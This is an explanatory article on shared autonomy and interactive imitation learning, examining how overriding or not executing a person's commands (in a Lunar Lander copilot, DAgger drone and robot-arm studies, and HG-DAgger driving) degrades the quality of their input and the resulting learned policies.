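# How overriding a person's suggestions degrades their input, and what that does to systems that learn from it

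## How people steer by watching the results of their own actions

In the computer game Lunar Lander, a player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags. Suppose an assistant program shares the controls. It receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, but not the location of the flags, which changes every round and which only the player can see. The player presses the key that pushes the craft left, towards the flags, but the craft is falling fast, so the program fires the main engine instead. The player presses left again, and the program levels the craft. After a few seconds of this, the player can hardly tell which movements came from the keys, and may start jabbing at them, hold one down, or give up and watch.

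Engineers call it shared autonomy when a person's input and a machine's decisions together control one system. The person is the pilot and the assisting program is the copilot. User input is anything the person sends to the system, such as a command, correction, label or grade. A suggestion is a key press for an action the person wants now, and the copilot overrides it by carrying out a different action. Overriding often helps, because people who need a copilot usually don't fly well. But the key presses are also the copilot's only evidence of where the flags are, so if overriding makes them worse, the copilot has worse information to act on.

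Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used this game as a test in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that consistently ignoring a person's suggestion and taking a different action "can degrade the quality of user input", because people performing a real-time control task rely on outcome feedback, which is what they learn by seeing the results of their actions. The claim is limited to consistent overriding during real-time control, so it doesn't cover the occasional correction of a mistaken press or a written instruction whose result arrives an hour later.

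Reddy and colleagues assumed that overriding a pilot degrades the pilot's input, but did not test it. They gave this as a reason for building a copilot that stays close to the pilot's suggestion, and their user studies compared success and crash rates with and without that copilot, not the quality of key presses under more and fewer overrides. For support they cited *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), in which people labelled a robot's movements with better commands without seeing those commands take effect. In a small pilot study, the labels matched the same people's own steering poorly. But those people were annotating a video, not competing with a copilot for control. Whether the claim holds for the lander player depends on how people steer.

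### The loop, and how an override breaks it

A person who steers looks at where the craft is, acts, sees what happens and adjusts. According to *How the timing of visual feedback influences goal-directed arm movements*, it takes at least 100 milliseconds for what the eyes see of a movement to alter that movement, and a computer mouse generally adds 50 milliseconds or more before the cursor responds. *The impact of varying cursor latency on visuomotor tracking* (Turner, Wiederman and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people following a slow target make roughly two corrections a second.

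Turner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in each pass through the loop. The first is the distance between the result and the target, as when the craft is still too far right. The second is the gap between the result and what the person expected, as when the craft moves less than the key press should have moved it. The pilot uses the first error to decide what to do next and the second to learn how the controls respond. An override leaves the distance to the flags visible but distorts what the pilot learns about the controls, because the movement on the screen no longer results from the key press.

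The link between action and result is most clearly broken when a person never sees the result. This happens to drone pilots and robot teachers when a computer records their commands but does not carry them out, and to drivers in the dark. To change lanes, a driver turns the wheel towards the new lane and then the other way to straighten the car. Xu (2016), in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control*, examined a finding by Guy Wallis and colleagues that when a driving simulator hides the road during the manoeuvre, drivers leave out the second turn and the car runs off the road. Cloete and Wallis attributed the omission to drivers acting as if the wheel's angle set the car's sideways speed, when in fact it sets how fast that speed changes. The mistake does no harm when the road is visible, because drivers see the car pointing at the verge and turn back. Late feedback also helps, since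 drivers who were shown where they had ended up after each trial could change lanes in the dark after several trials.

Xu also describes evidence that drivers can manage without constant visual feedback. In 1985, Godthelp blacked out the view for one to three seconds and found lane changes about as good as with full sight. Hildreth and colleagues later got a similar result with two seconds. Xu replies that two seconds are too short for a whole lane change, and that in both experiments the view came back at once, so drivers saw their errors and learned from them. One of Xu's own results is harder to reconcile with a need for visual feedback. Drivers changed lanes accurately in a real car without seeing the road, though they still made the error in a simulator, even one on a moving platform. Presumably they could feel the real car's motion through the forces on their bodies. Practice can also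 help. *Model-Based Prediction of Operation Consequences When Driving a Car* found that, after enough practice, people could follow a moving target with restricted sight of what their own hand was doing, apparently by predicting it. So people can steer without seeing every result if they can sense it some other way or have a good mental model of the controls. A newcomer at a keyboard can't feel the lander's motion and doesn't yet have such a model.

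In the lander scene, the player sees the result of somebody else's action, and what they learn from it depends on whether they know this. A player who doesn't know will attribute the movement to their own key press and learn something false about the controls, for instance that the left thruster is weak and needs a longer press. If the player knows, they can discount the result, but then they learn little from it. Experiments on slower games support this account of discounting. In *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, players revised their estimates of their own skill more after outcomes they attributed to themselves than after those they attributed to outside causes. *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs* reports the same discounting among people who suspected that someone had manipulated their results, and they were more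 likely to suspect this when the results were worse than expected. A pilot with the same habit would blame the copilot for crashes that the pilot's own presses had caused, and would see no reason to press differently.

People can partly work out who caused a result if they know what the other party tends to do. The 90 participants in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* won gold or rocks in territories where a hidden agent might have interfered. They blamed rocks most often on an agent called the Robber and credited gold most often to one called the Millionaire. This suggests that a predictable copilot would do less damage than an erratic one. But the participants weren't steering; they made one choice at a time and could think it over.

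A copilot can also follow the suggestion too late. It may level the craft before drifting left as asked, and by then the player has pressed something else. In the research that Turner and colleagues review, people already correct less often and more slowly when the delay is around 100 milliseconds. Past 300 milliseconds they largely stop moving ahead of the target to make up for the lag, and delays above 400 make the task too hard to be worth testing. Many people resort to "move and wait", in which they make a movement and pause to see its result before correcting it. People can get used to a constant delay. In one experiment the delay grew by a millisecond per trial, from 59 to 200, and participants learned to keep their finger ahead of their gaze. Varying delay is worse, at least in a target-shooting task where people scored better under a steady lag than under one that varied between 70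 and 270 milliseconds. A copilot that obeys some presses at once and others after a correction of its own would produce a varying delay. Reddy and colleagues also worried about computing lag. They rejected a standard learning algorithm that updates its neural network after every step, which can make the game stutter, and chose one that updates between rounds.

### What a system does with the input

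Three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, recur in the cases below. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step. In the lander experiments it consisted of small penalties for speed and tilt along the way, and a large positive or negative number at the end for a landing between the flags or a crash. The action value, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the policy from then on:

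*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current step, *r*₁ is the reward for the next, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

These definitions show why a learning copilot overrides people. The program treats a key press as one more sensor reading, alongside speed and tilt. If it always takes the action with the highest value, and that action is firing the main engine, it fires the main engine whatever key the person is pressing. In *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, a blog post on the same work, Reddy (2018) points out that some popular learning methods give no guarantee about how often they ignore the user. The person's suggestion has no built-in priority unless the designer adds a rule that favours it.

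How much harm bad input does depends on how the system uses it. An imitation learning system stores each situation with the action the person chose as its label, then fits a policy that reproduces those choices. DAgger, a widely used method, lets the learner act and has an expert label the situations it reaches with the right actions. In imitation learning, the kind of error matters more than the amount. In a simulation by Laskey and colleagues, a robot on a grid received random labels with probability 0.3 and still came to match its teacher, given more data. A consistent error does not average out this way, so a car that learned from the simulator drivers described above would learn to leave the road.

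A system can also treat a person's input as a clue to a hidden goal, and compute which goal would make that input likely instead of copying it. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a robot arm, ARAS, that takes a short run of simple commands and a camera image, updates a probability for each possible goal, and moves towards the most likely one. Its users succeeded in 92.8% of attempts, against 86% when they controlled the arm manually. Input can indicate the goal even when it is a poor action. One of the simulated pilots that Reddy and colleagues built flies badly because it ignores gravity and fires only the side thruster that points towards the flags, but its choice of thruster still shows the direction of the goal.

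The person may also grade the result. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes systems in which a teacher watches a robot and grades it, for example 0 for hitting an obstacle and 1 for finishing the task. Overriding does less direct harm to grades, because a pilot who has lost all sense of the controls can still see whether the craft landed between the flags. But one grade per flight provides very little information, and the review notes that people find it hard to rate behaviour consistently on an absolute scale. The lander copilot uses the pilot's key presses as clues and success at the end of the round as a grade, so an override can ruin the clues and leave the grade nearly intact.

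### How much a key press tells

User input is informative if it helps the system tell what the person wants or which action is right. In an invented example, a pilot wants to land at one of two sites, A or B, which are equally likely at the start. Each key press points to the site the pilot wants with probability *p*, independently of the other presses.

Before any press, the system's uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. After one press, the remaining uncertainty is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), so the press has provided 1 − *H*(*p*) bits of information. Each press for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each press for B divides them by the same factor. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of presses for one site minus the number for the other. To be 99% sure, the system needs odds of at least 99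 to 1. The lead grows on average by *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 per press, so the required lead divided by 2*p* − 1 is a close estimate of the number of presses needed.

| | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left after one press | 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits | 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits |
| Information in one press | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Factor by which a press changes the odds | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 |
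| Lead needed for odds of 99 to 1 | 3 (9² = 81, 9³ = 729) | 12 (1.5¹¹ ≈ 86, 1.5¹² ≈ 130) |
| Presses needed on average | 3/0.8 ≈ 4 | 12/0.2 = 60 |

When a pilot's rate of correct presses falls from nine in ten to six in ten, each press carries about one eighteenth as much information, even though most presses are still correct. Sixty presses are also too many for one round in practice. A round of Lunar Lander in the experiments lasted at most 1,000 steps at 50 steps a second, or 20 seconds, so the pilot would have to make three separate decisions every second for the whole round. Holding a key down does not help, because the repeated readings all come from one decision, and if that decision is wrong, so are all the readings.

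Having the wrong value of *p* is a worse problem than slowness, which arises only if the system has the correct value. Suppose the designers measured *p* as 0.9 when people flew alone, but it has since dropped to 0.6. The system still stops at a lead of 3 and computes a probability of 729/730, or 99.9%, that it has found the site. The actual odds are only 1.5³ = 3.375 to 1, so the chance that it has picked the wrong site is 1/(1 + 3.375), or about 23%. It stops after only about eight presses, and its own calculation doesn't reveal the error.

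The wrong value of *p* does more damage here than the pilot's clumsiness. At *p* = 0.1 a press carries 0.53 bits, the same as at 0.9, and a system with the correct value treats every press as its opposite.

Researchers often treat reliability as a fixed trait of the person. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) gives each simulated user in one experiment a constant level of expertise, β, which plays much the same role as *p*: users with a high β seldom send a mistaken command. Assistance sped up users at every level, and the less expert gained more. But if Reddy and colleagues are right, reliability also depends on the copilot. It falls as the copilot overrides more, so a value measured in solo flight no longer holds once the copilot is switched on.

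*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a joystick study, provides some evidence that people's input depends on what they see. Its robot inferred the user's goal from joystick movements, and in some conditions an interface showed users the robot's current guess. With any of these interfaces, the guess matched the real goal better and switched between goals less often than without one. The controller and the inference method were the same throughout, so the drop in switching must have come from how people moved the joystick. The study therefore measured a change in the quality of input, though the change came from showing people the robot's guess and not from carrying out more of their commands.

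## Drone pilots and robot teachers whose commands are recorded but not carried out

A lander copilot overrides only some key presses. In some methods of training robots, a person moves a joystick and a computer records each command as an example of the right action, but the robot carries out none of them. If ignoring people's commands makes those commands worse, the effect should be easiest to see with these methods. Engineers who used one on a drone described the problem six years before Reddy and colleagues wrote about copilots.

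### Why the learner has the controls

A program that learns only from a competent pilot's own steering gets no examples of how to recover from mistakes the pilot doesn't make. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, taught a small drone to fly between trees. Their pilot dodged each tree early, so most of the recorded pictures showed a clear path with trees off to the side. The trained program made small errors, and eventually the drone was heading for a trunk and closer to it than the pilot had ever flown. The recording contained no example of the hard turn needed to avoid it.

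*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), an earlier paper co-written by two of the same researchers, gives a worst case for this problem. If a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, and it runs for *T* steps, the chance of an error somewhere in the run is at most *T*ε. One error can take the learner into unfamiliar situations for the rest of the run, where it may go wrong at every step, up to *T* times. In the worst case, the policy therefore makes *T*²ε extra mistakes on average. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if no error led to another.

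Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which runs as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the computer records each situation with the expert's action.
2. The program trains a policy on these records.
3. The policy now controls the robot. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action they consider right, and the computer records this label without carrying it out.
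4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier records and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the designers keep the policy that does best in a final test.

DAgger has an optional setting that returns control to the expert at random moments, but the version without it often worked best. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert supplied the steering labels, but after the first round the expert's steering never moved the kart. A policy trained only on direct demonstrations kept falling off the track however many laps the expert drove. With one lap per round, DAgger produced a policy after 15 rounds that never fell off. Labels can evidently be good enough even when the expert doesn't see the results of their own steering, at least for a kart moving at a fixed speed on one track.

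The guarantee behind DAgger has the form

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε*ₙ* + a constant

where *J* is the total cost of a run, π is the learned policy and π\* is the expert's. The factor *u* is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards, so it is small when mistakes are easy to undo. The term ε*ₙ* is the error of the single policy that, looking back, best fits the labels from all *n* rounds. If *u* stays small, the extra cost grows with *T* and no longer with *T*².

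The formula assumes that the expert follows one fixed rule, π\*, which gives the same action whether they are steering or labelling. More rounds won't fix labels that break this assumption. If a pilot labels with harder turns than they would fly, the learner learns the harder turns, and *J*(π\*) is the cost of flying that way. If the labels contradict one another, no policy can fit them all and ε*ₙ* stays high.

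### The forest drone

The drone was a 420-gram quadrotor with a forward-facing camera. It flew ahead at a fixed speed and height, and the policy decided only how fast it should move left or right. It computed this command as a weighted sum of measurements from the camera picture, such as the direction of edges and the apparent motion of objects, along with a few others such as recent commands and sideways drift. The program found the weights by ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data:

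*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *R*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

Each row of *X* holds the measurements for one picture, *y* holds the pilot's commands, and *R* keeps the weights from growing too large.

From the second round on, the policy flew the drone while the pilot watched the camera picture and moved a joystick that had no effect on the flight. Ross and colleagues found that the pilot could easily choose between left and right but had trouble judging how hard to turn, and often commanded too sharp a turn. This is probably because pilots normally judge a turn by watching it happen, and ease off once a tree in their path slides out of the way. When the joystick has no effect, the tree stays in the middle of the picture and the pilot keeps pushing.

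Exaggerated commands make a policy of this kind turn too sharply, because its weights *w* are proportional to the commands *y*. If every command in the data were twice as large as it should be, every weight would double, and so would every turn the drone made. The commands in the opening demonstrations were the right size, however, so the fitted policy's turns would fall somewhere between the pilot's real turns and the exaggerated ones.

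The engineers dealt with this by drawing a vertical line on the camera picture. The line slid left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go if it obeyed, so the pilot could aim the line at a gap between the trees. This gave the pilot a predicted result in place of a real one. The prediction was rough because the line followed the stick at once, whereas the drone responded late and kept drifting sideways after a turn. Ross and colleagues describe one flight in which the drone was still rolling left after it had cleared the tree.

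The pilot's labels also came late, because the pilot had to react to what the drone was doing, which was often not what they expected. The remedy was to let the pilot label a recording played at one third of the speed. If a pilot takes 0.3 seconds to react, a drone flying at 1.5 metres a second covers 45 centimetres before the label arrives, but only 15 centimetres in the slowed replay. However, a recording cannot respond to a joystick, so this method rules out outcome feedback and leaves the pilot with only the line.

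The pilot could still take over or force an emergency landing to prevent a crash. The data therefore lacked many of the situations just before a collision, which are the ones DAgger is meant to collect. Ross and colleagues argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds if some policy of the chosen kind can keep the drone out of those situations.

Indoors, among artificial trees, the drone learned to get through all 11 practice layouts after three rounds, with no takeover by the pilot. Outdoors, the team again trained for three rounds in each of two places:

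| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | about one per 12 × 12 m | about one per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | about 1 m/s | about 1.5 m/s |
| Drone's average distance between failures | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| The same, leaving out branches, leaves and trees outside the camera's view | about 120 m | about 120 m |
| Pilot's distance | over 220 m, no tree hit | about 80 m between failures |

The forest drone had a sharper camera, which probably helped it with thin trunks. The drones avoided more than 680 trees over a total of 3.4 kilometres of flight.

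These figures show that people can train a useful drone this way with the line and the slowed replay in place, but not how much either remedy contributed. Ross and colleagues write that the line led to better commands, but they trained no drone without it for comparison. They saw the pilot over-turn, but they report no measurement of how far.

Their count of large commands is an indirect check on whether the drone learned to over-turn. In the park, the drone used more than a quarter of its full steering range to get past 41% of the trees, compared with 54% for the pilot. In the forest, the shares were 62% and 66%. A drone that had learned to over-turn would more likely have had higher shares than its pilot. But the term *R* also makes turns gentler, so the figures don't show whether the line fixed the fault. In the park, 61% of the drone's failures involved either the camera's narrow view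 or branches and leaves that were hard to see, so bad labels were not its main problem there.

### The robot arm

Laskey and colleagues, whom Reddy and colleagues cite for their claim about copilots, compared two ways of giving commands. Ten Berkeley students, who knew robotics but not the algorithms under test, taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. The arm could rotate at its base and extend or retract, and it succeeded if at least one object's centre ended up 10 centimetres or more from all the others. A neural network chose the arm's movements from an overhead camera image.

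Each student first watched a trained robot do the task and practised both methods. They then gave 20 demonstrations by direct control, followed by 40 more by direct control and, separately, labels for 40 runs of a learned policy in two rounds of 20. Half the students did the labelling before the 40 extra demonstrations, to even out the effects of practice and fatigue. The team trained two policies per student, combining the first 20 demonstrations with each set of 40 runs, and tested every policy on 30 new arrangements of the objects. The policies trained only on direct control succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%.

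It is tempting to put the gap down to the missing outcome feedback, but much else differed between the conditions:

| | Direct control | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Xbox game controller | Mouse |
| Timing | Live | Afterwards, on video at half speed |
| Help on screen | None described | A mark showing the size of the command |
| Effect of a command | The arm moves | None |
| Situations | Those the student's own steering led to | Those the learned policy led to |

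A half-trained policy gets the arm into awkward positions. Students who steered well never had to back the arm out of a corner or suddenly reverse it, but the labelled runs required both. The policies trained on labels therefore had more to learn from the same number of runs, and might have done worse even with perfect labels.

Laskey and colleagues tried to separate these causes by testing each policy on ten runs held back from its own training data. Policies trained by direct control differed from the student's command by 2.1 millimetres on average, with a standard error of 0.2, and those trained on labels by 3.4, with a standard error of 1.0. For rotation, the errors were 0.009 and 0.014 radians. They call both gaps statistically significant, but if the averages are treated as independent, they differ by only about 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. Comparing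 the policies student by student might give stronger evidence, since the same people trained both. But even a firm result would not show whether awkward situations or careless labels caused the larger errors, because the held-back runs contained both.

Five of the students took part in a better test of the labels, which compared each student's labels with their own commands in identical situations. Each student gave five demonstrations by direct control, then tried to reproduce the same commands in the labelling program. The correlation between the labels and the original commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation, the in-and-out movement of the arm. A straight-line fit to the labels would therefore account for 36% of the variation in the students' rotation commands and about 5% in their translation commands.

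That is poor agreement, but of a different kind from the drone pilot's. Correlation ignores scale, so a student whose labels were all exactly twice too large would have scored a perfect 1. The students' labels must therefore have differed from their steering in pattern, not just in size, for instance by coming late or pointing the wrong way. The low correlation for translation may also partly reflect the task. If a demonstration is mostly steady forward pushing, there is little variation to reproduce, and small slips of the mouse can outweigh it.

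The matching test doesn't rule out the device or the timing as other explanations for the mismatch. Pushing a thumbstick and dragging a mouse are different skills, and the students had just spent two hours, on average, learning both. The test also lacks a baseline. Nobody asked the students to label the same run twice, or to repeat their own commands with the game controller, so we don't know how closely people agree with themselves under good conditions, though some of the mismatch would surely remain.

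The students had slowed video and a display of the command, versions of the two remedies from the drone project. Their labels still matched their steering badly, which suggests that showing people the size of a command is a weak substitute for showing them its result. For the copilot claim, the study is best read as a warning that commands people give when nothing happens can differ greatly from those they give when the commands are carried out. It doesn't isolate the missing effect as the cause, and it tested only the case in which every command is ignored. A copilot that overrides one press in ten might degrade a person's input a tenth as much, or hardly at all.

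### How faultless labels can still produce a worse policy

Laskey and colleagues also prove that putting the learner in control can fail even when the supervisor's labels are always correct. In their example, a robot passes three forks and goes left or right at each. It can learn only two policies, "always left" and "always right". At the first fork, the correct choice is left. At the later forks, the correct choice is left if the robot is on the left-hand side and right if it is on the right-hand side.

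When the robot turns left at the first fork, it slips to the right-hand side with probability μ, which is at most 1/4. "Always left" therefore differs from the supervisor's choice an average of 2μ times per run, which is at most 0.5. "Always right" differs exactly once per run, at the first fork, so "always left" is the better policy.

Training amounts to choosing the most common label. A demonstration without a slip yields the labels left, left, left, and one with a slip yields left, right, right. Over many demonstrations, left is much more common than right, so learning from direct control is certain to choose the better policy.

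DAgger begins with *m* demonstrations. If *k* of them have a slip, the data contain 2*k* rights and 3*m* − 2*k* lefts, so rights are the majority when more than three quarters of the demonstrations have a slip. The first policy is then "always right", which takes the robot to the right-hand side on every run. The supervisor correctly labels each of these runs left, right, right. Each run therefore adds two rights and one left, so rights remain the majority and the robot keeps the worse policy even after infinitely many correct labels.

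This is consistent with the guarantee that Ross and colleagues proved in 2011, which compares the learner with the best policy in hindsight on the runs it actually made. On runs that all go to the right-hand side, "always right" is the better of the two policies because it gives the wrong answer one time in three, while the other does so two times in three. Laskey and colleagues compare this to a racing driver who turns off a paved road onto a dirt track and then drives the dirt track well. Most of the driver's decisions agree with the supervisor's, so the one that lost the race adds little to the error rate.

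The theorem shows that such a trap can exist, not that it is common. With μ = 1/4, the chance of falling into it is one in four after one demonstration and one in sixteen after two. After 20, the number the students gave, it would be about four in ten million. The trap also depends on a very crude set of policies, since a policy that could take account of which side it was on would match every label.

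Their simulations are less extreme. In one, a supervisor steered a point-like robot to a target, and its commands were reliable because they were computed. The robot was four times heavier in one region of the map, and the learner had to fit a single linear rule to all its data. Direct demonstrations stayed in the light region, and the learner came to match the supervisor. DAgger also sent the robot into the heavy region, which required different commands, and the learner's rule never fitted both regions. Across 100 random grid mazes, DAgger did better than direct demonstration when the policy was simple, and the two did equally well when the policy was flexible enough to copy the supervisor.

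More recent evidence favours labelling the learner's own situations. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes a robot that has to find and fetch objects from a pile. It succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes when trained on 26,373 labels from runs that the teacher controlled, and in 87.8% when trained on the same number from situations that the learner had reached, as in DAgger. With 111,555 labels, training on teacher-controlled runs raised success to only 78.8%, compared with 90.7% for DAgger. Going back to plain demonstrations would avoid the labelling problem, but it would make a robot like this one considerably less skilled.

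### What later studies measured

Robotics papers often repeat that people label badly when they can't see the results of their commands. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) states that people cannot drive well without this feedback, and *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) says that labelling afterwards is hard because human movement depends on timely feedback. *RoboCopilot* (2025) also calls such labelling difficult, especially for robots that handle objects. All three rely on earlier work for the point, so their agreement adds little evidence. The number of labels is also a problem. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) calculates that a 30-second task with 20 commands a second needs 600 labels for every run, and tired people make mistakes even when they can see the results.

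A puzzle game gives some idea of how much burden alone might explain. In *A User Study on Learning from Human Demonstration* (Packard and Ontañón, 2018), 20 people taught a program to solve small logic puzzles. With DAgger, they entered a move at every turn, but the program did not always make it. With SALT, the program handed over the game when it reached an unfamiliar position, and the person's moves then took effect. SALT learned faster and demanded less mental effort. The game waited for each move and its result was easy to foresee, so people did not need the continuous visual feedback that steering requires. DAgger can evidently do worse with human teachers even when the loss of that feedback plays no part, so some of the robot arm's 20-point gap may also come from burden.

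The most direct measurement of label errors comes from a driving simulator. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) showed people 16 staged drives, some good and some bad. While the car followed its set course, each person turned a steering wheel to show how the car should steer. A planning program had computed the correct wheel angle for every moment, so the researchers could measure the error in each label. In a pilot study with 34 people, the errors formed personal styles, such as correcting too much or too little, or responding early or late.

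A program can correct these errors once it has learned a person's style. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the difference between a person's label and the correct one. Its inputs were the labels just before and after that label and a few numbers describing the person's style. New users labelled the 16 drives so that the program could learn their style, and then taught a car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. Cars trained on the corrected labels reached the ball more often than cars trained by ordinary DAgger.

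Unlike the robot-arm study, this comparison is good evidence that bad labels make worse policies, because people used the same wheel and procedure in both conditions, and the conditions differed in whether the program repaired the labels. It is weaker evidence about why the labels were bad. The planner's angles are a higher standard than ordinary human steering, and the same people might make some of the repaired errors even when the car obeys them.

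An experiment could settle the matter by keeping the device, speed and situations the same and varying only whether the machine carries out the command. No one seems to have run that experiment yet, and work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly focused on avoiding the problem.

One way to avoid it is to leave the person at the controls and add random disturbances to their commands, as *DART* (Laskey, 2017) does. The person then has to recover from small errors, and the learner sees how. The person also still sees the result of each command, though slightly distorted. In a simulated task with a humanoid body and a program as the supervisor, the disturbances reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5% during training, while the half-trained policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the supervisor.

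Other systems require fewer labels from people. *VR-DAgger* (2026) describes a virtual-reality system that selects stretches of a robot's run, for example where the policy was uncertain, and has the operator label or correct only those. In *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026), people correct the robot while it works, and policies trained on those corrections then relabel its earlier runs. This spares people the tedium of relabeling those runs themselves, but a consistent error in their corrections could spread to the old recordings.

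The most common solution is to let the person take over. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *HG-DAgger*, partly because they expected people without full control to give worse labels. Even during a takeover, there can be a short period when the robot does not fully carry out the person's commands. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a many-jointed robot hand that would jerk if control switched instantly. The system therefore shows the operator their own pose beside the robot's so that they can line the two up, then shifts from the robot's last command to the operator's over two seconds. One second in, the hand is following an equal mix of the two commands, but the computer records the operator's command in full as the label. For those two seconds the operator is in the drone pilot's position, except that the hand follows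 their commands more and more closely.

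## Drivers who share the wheel with a learning car

DAgger has an optional setting in which the car follows some of the driver's commands. At each time step, the car carries out the driver's command with probability β and the learner's otherwise. Either way, the program records the driver's command as the label. This puts the driver in nearly the same position as the lander player, except that the overrides come at random.

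Kelly and colleagues used this setting as a comparison when they tested HG-DAgger, their method of learning from takeovers. They set β to 0.85 in the first round and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, so the learner did more of the driving as it improved. By the fifth round β was 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, so the car carried out fewer than half of the driver's commands.

| Round | β | Average unbroken run of driver's commands, 1/(1 − β) | Chance that control changes hands at a given step, 2β(1 − β) |
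|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 6.7 steps | 26% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 3.6 steps | 40% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2.6 steps | 47% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2.1 steps | 50% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.8 steps | 49% |

The change is larger for the driver than it looks from the fall in β. The chance that the car obeys ten commands in a row drops from about 20% in the first round to 0.03% in the fifth.

### Lag and overcorrection

Kelly and colleagues expected this switching to cause what they call perceived actuator lag. An actuator is a part that turns a command into movement, such as the motor that steers the wheels. The motor works normally, but the driver sees the car respond late and weakly because the learner controls some of the steps. In the fifth round, the driver waits an average of 1.25 steps before the car carries out one of their commands, compared with 0.18 in the first. If the car takes many commands a second, that wait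 would be too short to notice, and the driver would mainly notice the weak response.

Drivers tend to turn the wheel further when the car responds weakly. Suppose getting round an obstacle takes a steering angle of 10 degrees to the left, while the learner steers straight ahead. If the driver holds the wheel at 10 degrees in the fifth round, the car turns, on average, as if the wheel were at 4.4 degrees. To get the full turn, the driver has to hold the wheel at about 22.5 degrees, and the program records 22.5 as the correct angle. A learner that copied this label would turn more than twice as sharply as it should once it drove alone.

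The evidence that people do this comes from D. T. McRuer's work on aircraft pilots, cited by Kelly and colleagues. Pilots who know that a control system is altering their inputs often respond more strongly, and then pilot and system work against each other. A series of overcorrections can set the aircraft swinging, which engineers call a pilot-induced oscillation. Switching can also be dangerous when both parties steer well. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, give the example of an expert who would pass an obstacle on one side and a policy that would pass it on the other. Either choice is safe, but an even mixture of the two goes straight into the obstacle.

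A higher β gives the driver more control, which should improve the labels and make training safer. But at β = 1 the driver does all the driving, so the learner gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Kelly and colleagues doubt that every task has a value of β that works well for both driver and learner, and searching for one on a real car would be slow and risky. In the 2011 tests of DAgger, giving the learner full control after the first round often worked best, though that may be the worst setting for the driver.

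### Letting the driver decide

HG-DAgger, in which HG stands for "human-gated", replaces the coin with the driver's judgement. The learner drives until the driver sees the car getting into danger. The driver then takes over, steers back to safety and hands control back. Only the commands from these stretches become new labels. Kelly and colleagues write the rule as

*g*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is not in *P*, and 0 otherwise

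*a* = *g*(*x*) π*ₕ*(*x*) + (1 − *g*(*x*)) π*ₗ*(*o*)

where *x* is the current situation, *P* is the set of situations the driver considers safe, and *a* is the action the car carries out. The driver's policy is π*ₕ* and the learner's is π*ₗ*. The learner receives only an observation *o*, because the driver can see things that the car's sensors miss. Since *g* is always 0 or 1, the car never overrides a driver who has taken control.

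The learner had to drive along a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car about every 30 metres, each in a randomly chosen lane. It set its own steering angle and speed to weave between the cars. Kelly and colleagues first trained a policy on 10,000 labels from ordinary driving. They then trained copies of it further with either more demonstrations, DAgger or HG-DAgger, adding about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, the HG-DAgger policy learned fastest and most steadily, while the DAgger policy became unstable in the later rounds.

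The researchers repeated the test on a real car with simulated obstacles. One driver watched the simulated road and used a second steering wheel and set of pedals, while a safety driver monitored the vehicle. For HG-DAgger, the driver took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button.

| Test-car results | Demonstrations only | DAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
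| Road departures | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference from human steering | 0.117 | 0.106 | 0.083 |

The last row gives the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. By this measure, the HG-DAgger policy's steering angles were 21.1% closer to a human driver's than the DAgger policy's were.

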